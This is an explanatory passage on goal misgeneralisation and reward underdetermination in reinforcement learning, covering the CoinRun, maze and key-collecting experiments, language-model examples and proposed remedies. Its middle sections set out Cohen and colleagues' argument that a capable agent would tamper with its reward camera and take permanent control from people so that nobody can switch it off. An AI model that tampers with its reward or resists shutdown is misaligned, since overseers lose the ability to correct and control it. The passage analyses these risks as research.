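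The model of how people choose can be wrong too. Skalse and Abate show that the model with occasional mistakes still gives the right ranking if it misjudges how often people err, but not if it is wrong in any other way. The model of perfect choice gives the right ranking only if it is exactly correct. Learning the model of choice together with the reward function creates another ambiguity, because the same actions fit both a person who wants something and pursues it well and a person who wants the opposite and always fails.

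Other kinds of data can rule out some reward functions. If someone sees both outcomes of the button and says that A is as good as B, their judgement rules out the rival function. Watching the same person in several environments also helps, because a reward function then has to explain their behaviour in all of them. If an outcome was impossible in every environment observed, neither kind of data covers it, and its reward can take any value.

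## Agents whose rewards fit more than one goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward function is correct. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If two goals would have earned the same reward in every training situation, the rewards do not distinguish the one the designer meant from the other. The agent may then pursue either goal in a situation where they require different actions.

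### CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game with computer-generated levels. The player starts at the left, gets past monsters and other obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin always stood at the right-hand end, against a wall. Touching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points. The agent would therefore earn the same reward whether its goal was to get the coin or to go to the end of the level.

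Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. This happened with different random seeds too. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*: an agent keeps its skills outside the training range but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. If the agent had walked into monsters or got stuck, that would have been a loss of skill instead.

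An agent that ignores the coin can still touch it by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A program that only moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.5%. They suggest that the agent's skill with obstacles explains the difference. In one level, the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin is in view behind the agent.

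"Go to the end of the level" also fits more than one goal, since the agent could be heading for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues used a training method with two parts, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that predicts future reward. When they made the wall passable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there and kept moving right. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall and did not clearly change when a coin was visible. Training had therefore produced two wrong goals in the same agent, moving right in the actor and reaching the wall in the critic.

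Three other games gave similar results:

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere in the maze | Went to the corner |
| A yellow line somewhere in a maze | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Rewards for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

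Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or that give more frequent feedback. Collecting keys is an example, because the agent must find a key before it can open a chest.

They also propose a formal test for whether an agent is pursuing a goal at all. It compares how well two explanations account for the agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R)·η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d)·η(d).

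The first sum runs over possible goals R, and the second over fixed rules d that map what the agent observes to an action. The weights η are the plausibility of each goal or rule before anyone sees the path. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the first sum is larger but the agent earns little reward. In a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the goal's old location came from an agent with a goal. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. The experimenters constructed these paths themselves. They say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and for CoinRun they relied on the agent's behaviour instead.

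### How many exceptions training needs

Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, and rarer still with more such levels. The maze needed more variety. When the cheese was placed randomly in a region around the top right corner, the agent still headed for the corner unless the region was quite large. This is probably because an agent heading for the corner ends up close to the cheese anyway, so these examples barely distinguish the two goals.

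An agent with the wrong goal can lose very little reward in training. If an agent ignores the coin but still gets it in 55% of the levels with a moved coin, it loses 45% of the reward on those levels. If those levels make up 2% of all training levels, it loses 0.9% of its total reward. If only one level in 100,000 had a moved coin, it would lose 0.00045%, which would give training almost no signal for correcting the goal.

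*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a training method that does not depend on how common the exceptions are. The *regret* on a level is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent earns. The method tries to minimise regret on the levels where it is largest, rather than maximise average reward. The regret on a level with a moved coin is the same however rare such levels are, so training concentrates on them once it finds them. The paper proves that an idealised version of this method is robust against goal misgeneralisation, while maximising average reward is not. In its experiments, existing versions of the method still sometimes produced the wrong goal, but less often than ordinary training did. The method can only choose among levels that the designers' program can produce, so if that program never moves the coin, an agent pursuing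 either goal has zero regret on every level.

### A guide that leads the wrong way

The CoinRun agent received neither a reward nor a penalty for running past the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that kept going while it lost points. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes, receiving a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, the agent often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the route in case the partner disappeared.

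The experimenters then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it, was penalized repeatedly, and scored far lower than an agent that acted at random. It received its latest reward as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. That input had probably been of little use in training, because the original partner was always right.

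Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation more broadly. Their definition covers any learned function, whether or not it contains a representation of a goal. The behaviour only has to fit some unintended goal, and the system has to be capable of carrying out the intended one after a little further training or with a better prompt.

By this definition, a language model can misgeneralise without receiving any rewards. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had two unknown values, and the model in the dialogue asked for both before answering. When tested, Gopher also handled one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?". The examples fitted both "ask for the missing values" and "ask at least one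 question, then answer", although the prompt favoured the first because it included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a more recent test, in which a language-model agent moved through small grids with keys, doors and a target. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the target every time. It also picked up the key in 17% of runs in which the key had no use. This resembles the behaviour of the agent that collected too many keys, but the cause may be different. Langosco and colleagues chose their agent's training and could trace the habit to a shortage of keys. The language model may have learned from its training text to associate keys with progress, but other explanations are possible.

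### The box and the camera

The designers of CoinRun can move the coin in some training levels. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that some ambiguities are harder to remove, because the reward has to reach the agent through some physical process. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

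Imagine a box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. The box is always right, so the example leaves out the difficulty of defining what is good. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives it as its reward. From its past actions and rewards, the agent has to work out what determines the reward. Two hypotheses fit:

- The reward is the number on the box.
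- The reward is the number the camera sees.

In normal operation the two numbers are the same, so years of experience would fit both hypotheses equally well. The numbers differ if someone holds a piece of paper with another number in front of the camera.

| Situation | Number on the box | Number the camera sees | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A better day | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
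| A paper with the number 1 in front of the camera | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The third row refutes the hypothesis the designers intended. If the agent's goal is to make future rewards large, it now has a reason to control what the camera records but no reason to improve the world.

A CoinRun level with a moved coin favours the intended goal, but the corresponding example here favours the wrong one because the reward always comes through the camera. According to Cohen and colleagues, an agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people, and "no observation can refute that".

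Suppose the designers cover the camera themselves and press a button that tells the agent to disregard the reward. The agent could then adopt the hypothesis that the reward is the number the camera sees whenever nobody presses the button. This fits all the data, old and new. Similarly, adding a factor for each new example kept the polynomial alternatives to the straight line consistent with the data. But each such exception makes the hypothesis about the camera more complicated, and Cohen would like researchers to examine whether enough exceptions could make an agent disregard the hypothesis.

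The box is imaginary, but any reward based on sensors has the same weakness. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes an agent that is rewarded when its sensors show an apricot on a plate. The designers intended the agent to put a real apricot there, but a capable enough agent may find other ways to produce the same sensor readings.

### What the argument assumes

In the interview, Cohen sets out six assumptions about the agent and its surroundings. He also describes cases in which some of them fail.

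| Assumption | Where it may fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | Narrow tasks that a fixed way of acting can solve |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and tests hypotheses when a test is worth its cost | Agents that someone has deliberately designed not to |
| It does not consider the intended hypothesis far more plausible from the start | A chess program |
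| Testing the hypotheses costs little | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
| Some course of action would give it lasting control over its reward | Agents with very few possible actions |
| It can outwit people who try to stop it | Agents less capable than those people |

The third assumption is about inductive bias. Cohen expects a chess program to treat "I get a reward for winning" as far simpler than a hypothesis that involves the planet Earth and a computer that simulates the game, so the program would never test the second hypothesis. An agent that works in the physical world has to model cameras and computers anyway, so the hypothesis about the camera adds little complexity. Cohen concludes that designers would need an enormous inductive bias in favour of the intended hypothesis.

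The second, third and fourth assumptions jointly affect whether the test is worthwhile. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 points per step, could earn 1 per step by controlling the camera, and would have to give up 10 steps of reward, or 6 points, to run the test. If it gives the hypothesis about the camera a probability of 1%, the test has an expected gain of 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 points per remaining step, so it is worthwhile if more than 1,500 steps remain. At a probability of one in a billion, more than 15 billion steps would have to remain. An agent that counts only the next five rewards could gain at most 2 points, so it would not run the test at any probability.

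Cohen concludes that an agent satisfying all six assumptions would try to take control away from people permanently. With any less control, somebody might switch it off or uncover the camera, and the agent would value even a tiny reduction in that chance more than anything people might want to do with the same resources. The conclusion depends mostly on the last two assumptions, which are also the hardest to test safely. The paper analyses an idealised agent. Cohen thinks the outcome is likely in practice, though he allows that agents this capable could be decades away.

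*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that this kind of tampering can be seen as a form of goal misgeneralisation, like the behaviour in CoinRun. But the CoinRun agent earned nothing on levels where its path did not cross the coin, while an agent that covers the camera receives the maximum reward. The definition of Langosco and colleagues requires a low reward, so tampering meets it only if the number on the box counts as the true reward.

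### Keeping several goals open

Instead of settling on one goal, an agent could keep a list of all the goals that fit its training. Stuart Armstrong's proposal is easiest to see in a maze. Suppose an agent has learned to go through mazes to a red door, which was the only door and the only red object in each maze. It now enters a maze with a blue door and a red window. At least three reward functions fit its training:

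| Reward function | Reward at the blue door | Reward at the red window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching a red door | 0 | 0 |
| 1 for reaching a door | 1 | 0 |
| 1 for reaching a red object | 0 | 1 |

The first function no longer matters, because this maze has no red door. The agent can notice that the other two now imply different targets. If it visits both the door and the window, it earns the reward whichever function is right. Which it should visit first depends on the layout and on how plausible each function is.

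Each training episode also ended when the agent reached the door, so the data fit both a reward for arriving and a reward for every moment spent there. If an episode continues after the agent has visited both places, only the rewards for time spent there are still relevant. The agent could then stay by the more likely target, or move between the two if it assumes that staying in one place becomes less valuable over time.

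The agent can satisfy both functions here because it can visit both the door and the window. Asking is better when the goals conflict. Suppose two goals are equally likely and the agent can pursue only one. It earns 1 for pursuing the right goal and loses 1 for pursuing the wrong one. Guessing earns 0 on average, while asking first earns 1 minus the penalty for asking.

The method also works only if the right goal is on the list. If the designer wanted the agent to get out of the maze, and the blue door leads to a cupboard, the agent can visit both objects and still not do what the designer wanted. A robot that plans for the worst reward function on its list has the same limitation.

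Armstrong and colleagues call the general approach *concept extrapolation*: taking the concepts an agent learned in training and extending them safely to new environments. They tested a version of it on CoinRun. Their agent first trained on levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without rewards, and saved images from the first 50 time steps. An algorithm compared these with the training images and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose the right function by looking at two example images. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen function in place of real rewards.

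| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that only moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| Agent that maximises the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| Agent trained on the candidate that a person chose | 71.7% |

Armstrong and colleagues count this as more than a fourfold improvement because they subtract the 55.5% that the simple program achieves. The best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Unlike the standard agent, it had also practised on levels with moved coins, so part of the gain may come from the extra practice. The algorithm belongs to the company that ran the test, and the paper does not explain how it generates candidate goals. This is the most important step because a person can choose the right goal only if the algorithm proposes it.

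Shah and colleagues discuss a similar remedy, in which a system keeps many functions that fit the training data and defers to people when the functions disagree. They warn that a system that requires unanimous agreement may be too cautious to be useful. If it takes a weighted average instead, the result depends heavily on the functions' initial weights.

The box and the camera are a difficult case for this approach. An agent that tried to do well under both hypotheses would increase the number on the box and leave the camera alone, as the designers want. But if the agent treats its rewards as evidence, it could rule out the hypothesis about the box after a piece of paper accidentally came between the box and the camera just once. The designers would have to prevent the agent from drawing that conclusion, or let it ask a person and ensure that it didn't treat the answer as another signal to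 control.

### The case for the comparison with supervised learning

Shah and colleagues describe supervised and reinforcement learning in the same terms. An agent's *policy* is a function from what the agent has observed so far to its actions. Training scores the policy on a limited set of inputs, so different policies can score equally well, just as different image classifiers can fit the same training data. Inductive biases and random choices determine which of these policies the agent learns.

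Each part of the CoinRun experiment has a counterpart in the BERT experiment. Levels with the coin at the end correspond to sentence pairs for which word overlap gives the right answer, and levels with the coin moved correspond to pairs in which the subject and object are swapped. Adding some of the missing cases to the training data helped in both experiments. Langosco and colleagues connect their results to underspecification, and they say goal misgeneralisation is unavoidable in these games if the training method's inductive biases do not match what the designer wants.

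Suppose two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but in some other situation every policy that is optimal for one is very bad for the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that some highly capable agent then passes training perfectly and pursues the wrong objective in that other situation. Nothing rules out this agent if training may produce any capable agent that does well in the training situations. Like the no-free-lunch argument, the proof shows that a bad outcome is possible. It does not establish how likely that outcome is.

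An agent can leave its training range by getting better at its task. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop down trees in a small world where trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that any improvement in chopping earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

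### Counting goals

The number of goals that fit the rewards is little guide to which one training finds, so arguments of this kind don't show that the right goal is unlikely merely because very many others also fit. Infinitely many functions fit x² between −3 and 3, yet closely fitted ReLU networks all continue along nearly the same line outside that range. In the maze with the gem, the two obvious candidates were colour and shape. Based on their number alone, we would expect the agent to choose the gem half the time, but it did so 89% of the time.

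One reply is to count the possible settings of a network's weights instead of counting goals. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that a goal that is simple for the network restricts its weights less, so more settings produce it. Suppose a network has three weights between 0 and 1, and one goal requires one weight to lie within a band 0.01 wide, while another requires two weights to lie within such bands. The first goal takes up 1% of the possible settings and the second 0.01%, so a random search would find the first a hundred times as often. The post presents this as a guess, and nobody had tested it on the agents in question. A reader commented that the order in which a network learns things may matter more, since training moves step by step from its starting point and does not pick settings at random.

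As the objection says, a long list of possible goals is not evidence that a wrong one is probable, but the objection doesn't show that the right one is probable either. Shah and colleagues say that the concept of goal misgeneralisation doesn't predict which goal an agent will learn, and that inductive biases will typically make one candidate much more likely than the others. Experiments are needed to find out which one. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether knowing an agent's training procedure is enough to predict its behaviour. It covers agents from more than 100 different training procedures, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

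The counting objection has less force against the argument about the box and the camera. That argument needs only two hypotheses, and it includes the explicit caveat that a strong enough bias towards the intended one would defeat it.

### Reward as a cause or as an aim

Another objection is that an agent does not have to reproduce its rewards, as a supervised learner has to reproduce the correct outputs. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that rewards strengthen whatever computations led to them. An agent that earns rewards for picking up litter gets better at recognising litter, looking for it and putting it away. It does not have to represent the reward at all, and Turner expects that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal for its own sake.

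If that is right, it can be misleading to say that the CoinRun agent extrapolated a reward function. Training strengthened a habit of running right and jumping over things, and the habit continued when the coin moved. The results fit this description well. If the agent had held a single belief about its reward, the actor and the critic would not have disagreed about the wall. The agent that followed the wrong partner received its penalties as an input but did not use them to reconsider what it should be doing.

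Turner's objection does not solve the problem of underdetermination, which applies to policies as much as to goals. But it does weaken the claim that a trained agent contains a hypothesis about its reward. Cohen's argument depends on that claim, because an agent that has never considered where its reward comes from has no reason to hold a piece of paper in front of a camera.

In his interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. It cannot start each game with the right habits, so it has to work out during play what earns points. To do that, it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it might be able to change anything it observes. Cohen also doubts that an agent could earn far more reward than any person without trying to. He accepts that a system trained only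 for a narrow task such as chess may simply aim to win, as Turner's description suggests. In Cohen's terms, such a system has an enormous inductive bias towards one hypothesis about its reward.

The two arguments therefore apply mainly to different agents. Turner's description fits policies that act on habits from training, such as the CoinRun actor, while Cohen's argument covers agents that plan far ahead and infer their goal as they act. People disagree about how many real systems belong in each group. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of algorithms, and it asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter.

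The comparison with supervised learning is closest for an agent that learns a model of its reward from examples and plans with it. The reward model is an ordinary learned function, so everything that applies to learned functions outside their training range applies directly to it. The agent also learns a second function, which predicts the results of its actions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that improving this second function normally makes the agent more competent in new situations. But if the reward model is systematically wrong, the same improvement can make the outcome worse, because the agent plans more effectively towards the wrong goal.
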